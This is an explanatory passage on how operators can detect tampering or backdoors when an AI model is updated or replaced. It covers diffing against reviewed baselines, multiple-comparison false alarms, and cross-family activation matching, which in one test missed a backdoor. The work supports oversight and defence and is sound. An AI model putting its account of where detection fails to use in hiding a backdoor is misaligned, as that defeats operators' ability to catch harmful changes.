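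Some evidence suggests that an older reference can still work. In each of two model families, Minder and colleagues compared five models fine-tuned on false facts with the base model instead of the chat model that the fine-tuning started from, so the difference also included all the chat training. The fine-tuning's trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not fall significantly.

Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of at least one. Keeping the total risk at 5% requires limiting the risk to about 0.26% per comparison. In Kaplan's most sensitive setting, that stricter limit would raise the smallest reliably detectable change from 3.2 to about 4.4 points.

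If an operator trusts each version only because it resembles the previous one, any harmful change that one comparison misses becomes part of the reference for the next. The operator should therefore keep the earliest version that people have reviewed thoroughly, and compare each release with both that version and the release before it. Comparing with the previous release helps identify which update caused a change, while comparing with the reviewed version shows how much change has built up.

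### After a full replacement

If the developer replaces the model with one trained separately from scratch, the operator can no longer directly subtract the old model's activations or weights from the new one's, because the two models' coordinates don't correspond.

Activation-matched fine-tuning can partly compensate for the difference between the two models' activation spaces by training an extra map between them. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B served as the trusted model for two backdoored versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Triggered prompts scored 3.0 and 4.0 standard deviations above harmless ones, compared with 10.4 and 7.7 when the trusted model was also Qwen. For one backdoor, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant, so an operator who didn't know the trigger would probably have missed it.

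Two models can also differ for harmless reasons, such as their developers' different choices about which requests to refuse. The researchers had no formal way to separate such differences from tampering, even when the two models shared a base. An operator can use Kaplan's questions to compare any two models that give answers, but a separately trained replacement has no matched harmless fine-tune to show how much of the difference is ordinary. So the operator has to review the replacement's own responses before using it as the source of a new baseline.
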